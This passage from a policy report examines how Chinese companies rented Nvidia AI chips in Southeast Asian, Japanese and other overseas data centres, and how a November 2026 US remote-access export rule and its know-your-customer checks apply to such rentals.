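The first overseas customers were largely Chinese companies expanding abroad, and they still matter. Tencent Cloud presents its Hong Kong business as a gateway for mainland companies going overseas. Huawei plans to help 100 Chinese brands and 100 software partners establish themselves in Europe, according to ABI Research. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times in September 2026 that the cloud companies were moving beyond Chinese customers and competing for local customers and AI infrastructure contracts. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in that story, but the companies' own customer lists support his claim.

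In Malaysia, Ryt Bank uses a Tencent service for conversational banking with more than 1.5 million users. Tencent has traditionally been strong in games and social entertainment, and now seeks customers in finance, manufacturing, energy and utilities. More than 7,000 European organizations use Huawei's cloud, according to Techzine's *Huawei Cloud gets third Availability Zone in Ireland*. Governments also buy cloud services. Saudi Arabia favors online services for government projects under what TrendForce describes as a cloud-first policy, and Alibaba is offering its Brazilian region to public institutions as well as companies.

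Few of these customers have reason to train a large model. A bank that runs a chatbot needs a finished model and enough accelerators to answer its users. One AI developer with thousands of chips matters more for a rule about training runs than all 7,000 of Huawei's European customers, if none of them trains a large model.

Worldwide, American companies are far ahead. Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* gives two sets of figures, from the research firms Synergy (July 2025) and Gartner (infrastructure services in 2024):

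| Provider | Synergy, July 2025 | Gartner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30% | 37.7% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 23.9% |
| Google | 13% | 9% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 7.2% |
| Huawei | 2% | 4.1% |

These shares include the Chinese market, where Alibaba and Huawei are strongest and American companies are weak, so Alibaba's and Huawei's shares elsewhere are probably much smaller. Southeast Asia is an exception for Alibaba, whose share there rose from 3.7 percent in 2018 to 15.2 percent in 2023, according to Yang and Li's *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall* (2025). Huawei Cloud reported in July 2026 that Gartner ranks it third in Thailand by revenue from infrastructure services. Fierce Network reports that Huawei's public cloud revenue outside China grew by more than 50 percent in 2024 but does not give the 2023 figure.

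These figures measure sales of cloud services in general, so a provider could have 15 percent of a region's cloud market and host hardly any of its AI training.

### Why hosts and customers choose them

Price is the simplest reason to choose a Chinese cloud provider. ABI Research considers it almost always the most important factor in choosing a public cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa, and finds that Chinese companies charge significantly less than Western ones. It cites United Bank for Africa, a Nigerian bank that gave Huawei a $3 million contract because Huawei's storage was cheap and easy to expand. Some customers want something only a Chinese company can offer. For example, a foreign games publisher that works with Tencent benefits from Tencent's experience of the Chinese market and may find that market easier to enter.

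Yang and Li studied Alibaba and Tencent in five Southeast Asian countries between 2015 and 2024 to find out why governments that worry about data sovereignty let Chinese companies run important infrastructure. Chinese law expects companies to assist with intelligence work, which is a concern for host governments. Yang and Li argue that the two companies overcame this concern by collecting security certifications, building clouds under local control, forming alliances with local businesses and legally separating their overseas operations from the Chinese parent. In return for market access, the governments got data centers and training for their workers.

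This plausibly explains why the host countries agreed, but case studies of two successful companies are not enough to establish how often the same strategy fails. The legal separation may convince a Malaysian regulator that a local subsidiary keeps its data away from China, but the subsidiary is still subject to American chip controls, which depend on its ultimate parent company.

Opinions differ more about Chinese providers' prospects in the Gulf. TrendForce cites Rest of World as saying that the Chinese companies embraced AI faster than their American rivals and adapted to local security concerns. Roy Chua of the research firm AvidThink told Fierce Network that countries uneasy about Western export controls may want an alternative to American AI technology. But Matt Kimball of Moor Insights and Strategy expects the Middle East to keep leaning toward Western cloud providers. Amazon, Google,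 Microsoft and Oracle had a combined 15 cloud regions in the Middle East and North Africa, according to TrendForce's 2025 article, so the Chinese companies are still catching up.

### What the providers ask of their customers

Customers of a Chinese provider's overseas cloud region must meet the provider's terms and the host country's requirements. Tencent lets a customer use one account for all its regions worldwide, so its check on a new customer could be the only one before that customer rents servers in Frankfurt, Riyadh or Bangkok.

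Tencent is more selective about some of its capacity. In February 2026, customers had to contact its sales staff to get servers in its third Jakarta zone, and only financial companies could apply for its finance regions in China. Since Tencent already screens these customers, it could presumably also screen those who want thousands of accelerators. It also sells identity-check software, which Aye Solutions and YTL Communications use in Malaysia to verify their customers electronically.

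None of this amounts to the beneficial-owner checks in the IaaS proposal. It is unclear how closely Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent examines a customer's ownership before renting out a large cluster. A Chinese cloud company would normally know a large domestic developer such as iFLYTEK, so an unfamiliar company registered in Singapore with investors elsewhere would be a better test of its ownership checks.

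The law governing the contract can vary too. Singapore law may well govern Alibaba's international contracts, because the business has its headquarters there, but a customer who signs with a local subsidiary or partner may have a contract under local law. Huawei depends on partners for sales, and Huawei Cloud (2026) issued new worldwide policies for them in January. In such a sale, the partner may know who the customer is while Huawei knows how much computing power the customer uses. Any checks they make under their own contracts produce private records, which they do not have to send to US or EU authorities.

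### What outsiders cannot see

To judge whether a large training run was possible in, say, Alibaba's Johor region, an outsider would need to know the number and type of its accelerators, which customers rent them, and what share of the time they are in use. The region lists include none of this. Each of Alibaba's two Johor zones counts as one zone whether it holds a few racks of accelerators or many thousands of chips.

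Company announcements tend to report growth without a baseline. Techzine reported that Huawei's third Irish zone was supposed to make data center capacity there "grow five times faster," but gave no capacity in megawatts or servers. Tencent Cloud announced in November 2025 that its number of international clients had doubled in a year, without giving either number. Even an accurate count of the accelerators wouldn't show whether one developer was renting a whole data center hall for months or hundreds of companies were sharing it to run chatbots.

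## How Chinese companies came to rent Nvidia chips abroad

From late 2023, a Chinese cloud company needed an American license to buy Nvidia's best chips for its Malaysian region, and it was unlikely to get one. A Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to the Chinese company. The remote access rule of November 2026 closed this gap.

### A license for chips but not for computing

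The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in October 2022 and added the H800 and A800 a year later, according to Asia Times. From 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for an entity if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained that the aim was to keep such companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

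For other buyers, the rule depended on the destination country. Exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Qatar, although BIS would presume approval unless the buyer was Chinese. They needed no license for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Japan, so a local data center company there could import any number of H100s. This is probably one reason the rental business grew in Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

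Renting the chips out raised a separate question, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already answered. In October 2008, a company asked whether US export rules covered the sale of computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that such a service was outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also said that the provider was not the exporter if a customer sent the results of its computing abroad. In 2014, BIS addressed the same question for software that customers use online without downloading, in an opinion that DeButts (2014) counted as its third on cloud services.

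Under this advice, a provider still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS was also answering one company's letter, which described customers sharing a pool of machines and a provider that could not see what they ran. Reserving a hall of Nvidia servers for three years is a rather different arrangement. Even so, WilmerHale describes the 2009 opinion as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

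BIS knew about the gap when it wrote the 2023 rule. It asked the public what more it should require when customers use IaaS providers to develop large AI models. That request is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the rule had covered rentals all along. The IaaS proposal followed three months later but dealt only with American providers.

Most of those involved believed that the rentals were legal. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports Nvidia's position that the export rules allowed them by design. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and introduced a bill to extend them. BIS supported the bill, according to WilmerHale, which suggests that the bureau doubted its own powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become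 law. WilmerHale describes the earlier position as "less settled", which is more careful than Tan's "perfectly legal" and probably more accurate.

Tan points out that BIS could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but chose not to. For chips going to Malaysia or Japan, it would first have had to require a license. Tan also suggests that Washington may have left the gap open on purpose, to keep some view of what Chinese companies were doing, protect American sales and keep a threat it could use later. This is speculation, but it fits how long the gap lasted.

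### The AI Diffusion Rule and the warning of May 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country except Japan, Australia and 16 other allies. For many other countries, BIS would have presumed approval up to a national cap. A buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, an amount the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Data center companies could apply for a general authorization, which restricted what they did with the chips and required reports to BIS, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

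Accounts differ on how the rule would have affected rentals. TechSpot says it banned leasing restricted computing power overseas to Chinese customers. Tan mentions only "limited steps" toward restricting cloud access, which better matches Mondaq's summary, since most of the controls applied to shipments. The effect would have varied by country. INF Tech's Indonesian supplier bought about three times the yearly allowance, so its seller would have needed a license or some other authorization. Tencent's reported supplier keeps its chips in Japan and Australia and could probably still have bought them under the rule.

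The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and a companion provision extended this control to some weights produced outside the United States. A Chinese company that trained such a model on rented chips might have needed a license to transfer its weights to China.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations until the remote access rule removed it in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

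In the same month, BIS warned companies about training models for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) is dated 13 May and describes three activities that might need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
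- putting chips that a provider already has to that use;
- supporting such training as a US person.

In each case, a supplier needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a commercial chatbot for Alibaba did not meet that condition. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in the IaaS proposal, so suppliers could not escape the requirement by choosing not to find out. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

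In accompanying guidance, BIS told exporters to examine more closely data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Suppliers now had a reason to be careful about Chinese customers, but no general duty to refuse them or report them to BIS.

### How a rental works

The Nvidia chips that INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented had passed through several companies. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres's parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, but Aivres could deal with Nvidia because it is American. Aivres sold the servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company, for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia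 kit through a maze of middlemen* reports that Indosat bought them only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as a customer.

An operator has good reason to sign a customer before buying chips, because the chips are expensive. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly supplies Tencent, agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for $272 million, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million. These figures come from an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, so they may be unreliable. If they are right, the customer pays about $3 per chip per hour, and the contract is worth about one and a half times the purchase price of the chips. The operator also has to pay for electricity and the building.

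Three years is fairly short for these contracts. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Many operators will therefore have had years left on their contracts when the remote access rule arrived.

The operator's contract may not name the company using the chips. Almost all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026, 30.5 billion yen, came through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection describes the end customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

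The building that houses the servers may belong to yet another company. DayOne, a landlord with data centers in Singapore, Johor, Batam and Tokyo, began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data center company that still owns 25 percent of it. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies can either buy computing power in Southeast Asian data centers or install their own server cabinets there. Only companies that rent someone else's servers avoid the 2023 rule.

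Chinese companies can send training data abroad over the network or by plane, and bring the finished model back the same way. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, and had rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times that "you can export your data to train your model. Then you import it back". He has an interest in this business, but his description matches the Journal's.

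Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad because they still prefer them for training, where Nvidia's mature software saves engineering work. Once a model is finished, they increasingly use Chinese chips to answer users' queries, according to TechSpot. In January 2026 BIS began considering exports of the H200 to China case by case, but the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, remained off limits there. Chinese companies could in theory also rent chips in the United States, but Tan thinks they mostly prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

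### The documented rentals

These are the main public cases. In all of them the chips were supposed to stay where they were, and only computing power went to the Chinese user.

| Chinese user | Holder of the chips | Location | Reported quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Non-Chinese operators | Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region | No figure |
| Unnamed company with four engineers | Malaysian data center | Malaysia | About 300 servers |
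| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | About 2,300 chips in 32 racks |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka and Sydney | A large part of 15,000 chips |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | Southeast Asia | Much of $4.6 billion of equipment |

The reports on Alibaba and ByteDance matter most, because these companies train some of China's leading models, but they are also the least detailed. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that both companies were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The shift had accelerated since April of that year, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. According to TechSpot's summary, the companies do "portions" of their large training runs abroad on chips related to the A100 and H100, but the summary doesn't give the number of chips or name an operator. Senator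 Maria Cantwell repeated the claim in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in November 2026, but MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* makes clear that she was citing press reports, so her letter is not separate evidence.

DeepSeek is an exception. According to TechSpot's account, it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the export bans to keep training inside China.

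The evidence on INF Tech is better because the *Wall Street Journal* traced particular racks through named companies at a stated price. The 32 racks hold 72 chips each, for a total of 2,304 chips, or about 83 million TPP by National Law Review's figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat's machines were in Jakarta and lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. PC Gamer's headline is wrong that the chips made "their way to China".

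In Tencent's case, the chips and contracts are well documented, but the customer's identity is not. Tan describes a single $1.2 billion Tencent contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan, which simplifies the original reporting. The *Financial Times*, as quoted in Wccftech's *China's Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, described multiple contracts, worth more than $1.2 billion in total, for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. The chips include B300s as well as B200s, and Datasection announced them for Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

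The *Financial Times* named Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. *Barron's* relied on one person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no". The identification is likely to be right, since both newspapers named Tencent and its president spoke in November 2026 of Chinese companies leasing capacity abroad. Datasection has kept buying servers, ordering 635 with 5,080 B300s for $325 million in May 2026, but it has not publicly tied that order to any customer.

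### Megaspeed and suspected diversion

Diversion, unlike rental, involves sending the chips themselves to a buyer or country for which a license is required, usually using false paperwork. A company can rent out some of its chips and divert others, and US authorities suspect that Megaspeed did both.

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. Shilov put its Nvidia purchases at roughly $2 billion in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which drew on the *New York Times*. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Bloomberg later estimated the purchases at about $4.6 billion from trade records and reported that Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to Alibaba. At the prices Datasection and Indosat paid, $4.6 billion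 would buy very roughly 70,000 to 105,000 chips. That would make Megaspeed far larger than the other operators in the table, but the comparison is loose because its purchases included older models.

If Megaspeed was independent of its Chinese founders and kept the chips in its own data centers, it was in the same position as Indosat. If its ultimate parent was still in China, it needed a license to receive the chips, wherever it kept them. Sending chips on to China without a license would have been a violation no matter who owned Megaspeed.

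The public evidence that chips were diverted to China is suggestive but limited. In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia. US officials were troubled that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, which would have made it easy to ship elsewhere after the visit. They suspected some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof, according to an Arabic summary of the *New York Times* report, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Nvidia said there was no evidence of smuggling, but it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records.

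Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere, Global News reports. Malaysia is looking into whether chips were re-exported. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged anyone at the company, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba unit in Singapore. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The department based the listings on a risk of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion happened.

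Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the department had left out the designation that extends an Entity List entry to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission should matter only for weaker ones. That seems right. Malaysia's response may matter more for the machines Megaspeed already has, since the country's trade ministry plans to tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

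### Chinese clouds as tenants

Alibaba and Tencent therefore appear in the rental market as both providers and customers, sometimes in the same place. Tencent announced its own Osaka region in April 2025, according to w.media's *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* (2025). Some of the chips it reportedly rents are in a Datasection facility in the Osaka area. Alibaba has its own regions in Malaysia, where Megaspeed also operated. Huawei does not appear as a customer in any of these cases, and it can put its own accelerators in its regions.

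It is unclear whether Alibaba or Tencent offers any of this rented capacity to cloud customers. They may need all of it for their own models. But since the 2023 rule, renting Nvidia chips abroad has been much easier for Chinese cloud providers than buying them, so their overseas regions could well run on other companies' hardware.

Suppose the Shanghai developer rents such chips from Alibaba Cloud in Kuala Lumpur. The developer's contract is with Alibaba. The Malaysian operator that holds the chips has a separate contract with Alibaba, or with an intermediary like NauNau, and may never hear of the developer. An American exporter that asks the operator for its customer list will at best find Alibaba on it. To find out who is training a model, someone also has to ask Alibaba for its customer list.

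Under the 2009 advice, no provider in that chain had to ask who the customer was. The public knows this much about Datasection partly because it is a listed company and must tell investors about its large contracts, whereas a private operator in Johor has no public shareholders to inform.

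## The November 2026 rule that ties customer checks to American chips

The remote access rule requires foreign operators to get an American license for large rentals of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and requires their suppliers to find out who their customers are. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when BIS published it, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but the rule covers the chips BIS already controlled.

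### What section 744.24 covers

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from Macau or a D:5 country. As in the 2023 rule, a company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. There are 22 D:5 countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), but the rental market mainly involves China.

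The section covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content normally fall outside the EAR, but according to Morrison Foerster, suppliers cannot rely on that allowance if they know of a prohibited use. A server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips is therefore covered. The section applies to data centers in any foreign country, and none of the EAR's usual license exceptions are available.

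National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s, would pass the threshold. Five of the 72-chip racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would also pass it, and INF Tech had 32. If all of Datasection's 15,000 chips were B200s, Tencent would pass it by using just over 2 percent of them. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by saying that this much computing power can be used to train or run advanced models.

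The threshold applies to the capacity that Chinese and other covered companies receive, whatever the size of the data center. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 300 of them to Alibaba and stay below the threshold. Renting 40 each to ten Chinese start-ups would put the operator above it, because their combined capacity counts.

The rule also adds together capacity at "linked data centers", which are separate sites that pool resources and workloads over a network. An operator therefore cannot avoid the requirement by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The rule is less clear about a Chinese developer that rents 300 B200s from each of five unrelated operators. Running one training job across all five might link them, but no operator would necessarily know about the others. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be important subjects for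 comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

### What a supplier has to find out

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the IaaS proposal. A note to section 744.24 goes further and requires suppliers to use the data center's own KYC records to show that they did not know. If the data center refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

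The ownership checks are wider than the license requirement. Whether a license is required depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the checks cover any direct or indirect ownership or control of the customer by anyone in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) merges the two by describing the license requirement as covering companies that Chinese persons own or control. Most of the other law firms describe the requirement in terms of headquarters alone, which is closer to the operative text.

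The difference matters, for example, to a start-up whose founders left Beijing and whose Chinese investors hold 40 percent of its shares. It has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, so on a literal reading nobody needs a license to serve it. But the checks would reveal the Chinese investors, and the supplier would have to judge whether their stake changes that. BIS wrote the ownership check to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that the note may extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. The IaaS proposal sets a 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners, but the note sets none for ownership or control, so a cautious supplier may refuse to sell to an operator with doubtful customers.

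The rule also covers computing power that benefits a Chinese company indirectly. According to its preamble, a license requirement can arise when a data center serves a non-Chinese customer that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. An Australian developer that trains a model in Malaysia and supplies it to Alibaba could be such a customer. To rule out this possibility, a server supplier would have to know something about the business of its customer's customers, which would be difficult.

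BIS had used KYC checks differently ten months earlier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The seller also must not divert foundry capacity from American customers. Under the KYC condition, the Chinese recipient must screen its remote users for unauthorized parties, such as those barred under part 744 of the EAR.

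An ordinary Chinese AI company could pass that screening, but in a Malaysian data center its nationality triggers the license requirement. The January conditions are therefore more permissive about who may use the chips, but they apply only to less powerful ones such as the H200. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping chips including the H200, so the conditions may not matter much at present.

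### Chips that are already in a data center

Section 744.24 continues to apply after a sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B200s for local customers, loses some of those customers, and offers 500 of the chips to Tencent. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", as if the operator had handed the chips to someone else. The operator needs a license even though the chips have not moved, and even if another company imported them.

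So that operators know about this, a supplier that ships without a license must notify the recipient. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) identifies this duty as section 744.24(e). The recipient must also follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review. BIS can separately inform a company that it needs a license for particular items or customers, so the agency can act on its own information without waiting for a supplier to notice a warning sign.

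Operators that were already serving Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. A&O Shearman calls this period a "license application window", but applying within it is not enough. BIS is slow, so an operator that applies in January could miss the deadline. The deadline applies to anyone providing a "significant" volume of computing power, a term the rule does not define here. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both think it probably means more than 12,000,000 TPP.

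An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS presumably means that it could stop the operator from buying more American chips. This threat is serious for a company that replaces its hardware every few years, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs for a five-year contract with Alibaba.

The exception for recommender systems applies only if the data center provides computing power solely for tools that rank, filter or suggest products or content to users, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video app could use it for the system that selects the next video. The app would lose the exception if it also used the same chips to train a language model, or if the system generated any content. A supplier would struggle to check this if the cloud provider does not monitor what its customers run.

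### Rentals since 2023

In the preamble, BIS also reinterpreted section 744.23, which since 2023 has required a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau. Most companies thought this covered only chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says it always covered chips supplied on the entity's behalf too, including when a Chinese company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

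Unlike section 744.24, the 50 percent test has no minimum number of chips. If a small data center had 400 B200s and rented 250 of them to a Chinese company, the rental would be below 12,000,000 TPP but above 50 percent. A data center that rented the same company 1,000 of its 10,000 chips would be far below 50 percent but would now need a license under the new section.

BIS's reading has some merit. The word "for" can include buying on someone's behalf, and Indosat reportedly ordered its Blackwell servers only after the server maker had found INF Tech to use them. The 2009 advice that cloud services were outside the EAR concerned the service itself and did not expressly address shipping a server that a particular Chinese customer had already reserved.

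The main difficulty is that BIS gave no sign of holding this view while the rental market grew openly. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats such rentals as lawful before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". A supplier that now discloses an old sale admits to a violation, even though its own lawyers may have told it the sale was legal. If it keeps quiet and BIS turns out to be right, it will have ignored a direct invitation to come forward.

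### Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS chose them because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement applies regardless of intended use, so a Thai university that wants a few H200s needs a license, as does an operator with Chinese customers. Chinese cloud companies have regions in all five countries. Japan is not on the list, and a Japanese operator such as Datasection can still import chips without a license if it complies with section 744.24.

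Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore stock its Johor data center with B200s without a license. But section 744.24 has no exception for American operators, so the company needs a license to rent 400 of those B200s to Alibaba.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Commerce also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. These threats give Malaysia a reason to monitor its own data centers, in addition to the rule's requirements for individual companies.

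Law firms describe the license requirement for the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight presents it as new, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman describes a return to the earlier system, in which exports to the UAE need a license only to the extent that a separate July 2026 rule, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates", requires one. Applications under that rule have a presumption of approval. A&O Shearman's account is more plausible, since exports to the UAE already needed a license in 2023. The November rule probably names the country separately because the July rule gave it special treatment.

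The summaries give Saudi Arabia less attention because its treatment is not new. The country belongs to Country Group D:4, for which the rule restores the earlier license requirement, again with a presumption of approval. But in both Gulf states, BIS still presumes denial for most sales to a company with a Chinese parent, and section 744.24 applies to operators that rent to one. If Mobily bought a thousand B200s for ByteDance's planned Saudi region, the presumption of approval for Saudi Arabia would not by itself determine whether the deal could go ahead.

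### Four rentals under the rule

If Alibaba wanted to install its own B200s in its Kuala Lumpur region, the supplier would need a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Suppliers have needed a license for such sales since 2023 because Alibaba is headquartered in China, and they now also need one because the chips would go to Malaysia. Alibaba may also have older chips abroad that it bought lawfully before the 2023 rule. About 2,400 of Nvidia's A100s would be enough to exceed the threshold, and if they serve Alibaba or other Chinese companies, the February deadline appears to apply to them.

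In the second case, Alibaba Cloud rents 1,200 of a Malaysian operator's 2,000 B200s. That is 60 percent of the operator's chips and about 43 million TPP, more than three times the threshold. If the chips are already there, the operator must have a license by 17 February to continue. BIS would also claim that whoever supplied them for this purpose after November 2023 should have had a license. If the operator orders more chips for Alibaba, its supplier needs a license for Malaysia and another authorization for the use, although one application may well cover both.

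The rule treats renting a B200 more leniently than buying one. BIS applies a presumption of denial to an application for Alibaba to own the chip in Malaysia, but it reviews an application to rent Alibaba the same chip there case by case. The difference may matter little if BIS refuses nearly all the rentals, but it could also let the agency approve some of them with conditions.

Suppose that Alibaba Cloud uses the rented chips to run a chatbot for an Indonesian bank. The operator is providing computing power to Alibaba, and section 744.24 covers access "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. A license therefore appears necessary if the capacity that Alibaba rents is above the threshold, even if the bank uses only a small part of it. That appears true even though the only Chinese company that benefits is the seller, and the bank is not the kind of customer BIS is worried about. The recommender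 exception does not apply because the chatbot generates text.

BIS's reading of section 744.23 could lead to a different answer because it refers to the "remote end user", which here is arguably the bank. Alibaba would still be covered if it had bought the chips indirectly. The operator would have to raise these points in its license application, where the bank's contract might persuade BIS that the capacity was not going to Chinese developers.

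In the fourth case, the Chinese company rents 5,000 B200s in Virginia from an American provider. National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not cover this rental. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and these chips have never left the United States. The 50 percent test fails for the same reason. The IaaS proposal would have required the provider to identify the customer and report a large training run, but it is not in force. A Chinese developer can therefore rent 5,000 B200s in Virginia without a license, although 334 in Singapore would require one.

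This makes some sense if Washington cares mainly about chips it cannot easily inspect or seize, but less if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, which is the reason BIS gives for the rule. Section 744.24 does not forbid large rentals in the United States, though political pressure may prevent them and Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid renting there.

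### What BIS would find out

BIS gets some information automatically and some only if it asks.

| Information | Who provides it | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the Chinese company and the capacity it would receive | License applicant | Before the licensed transaction |
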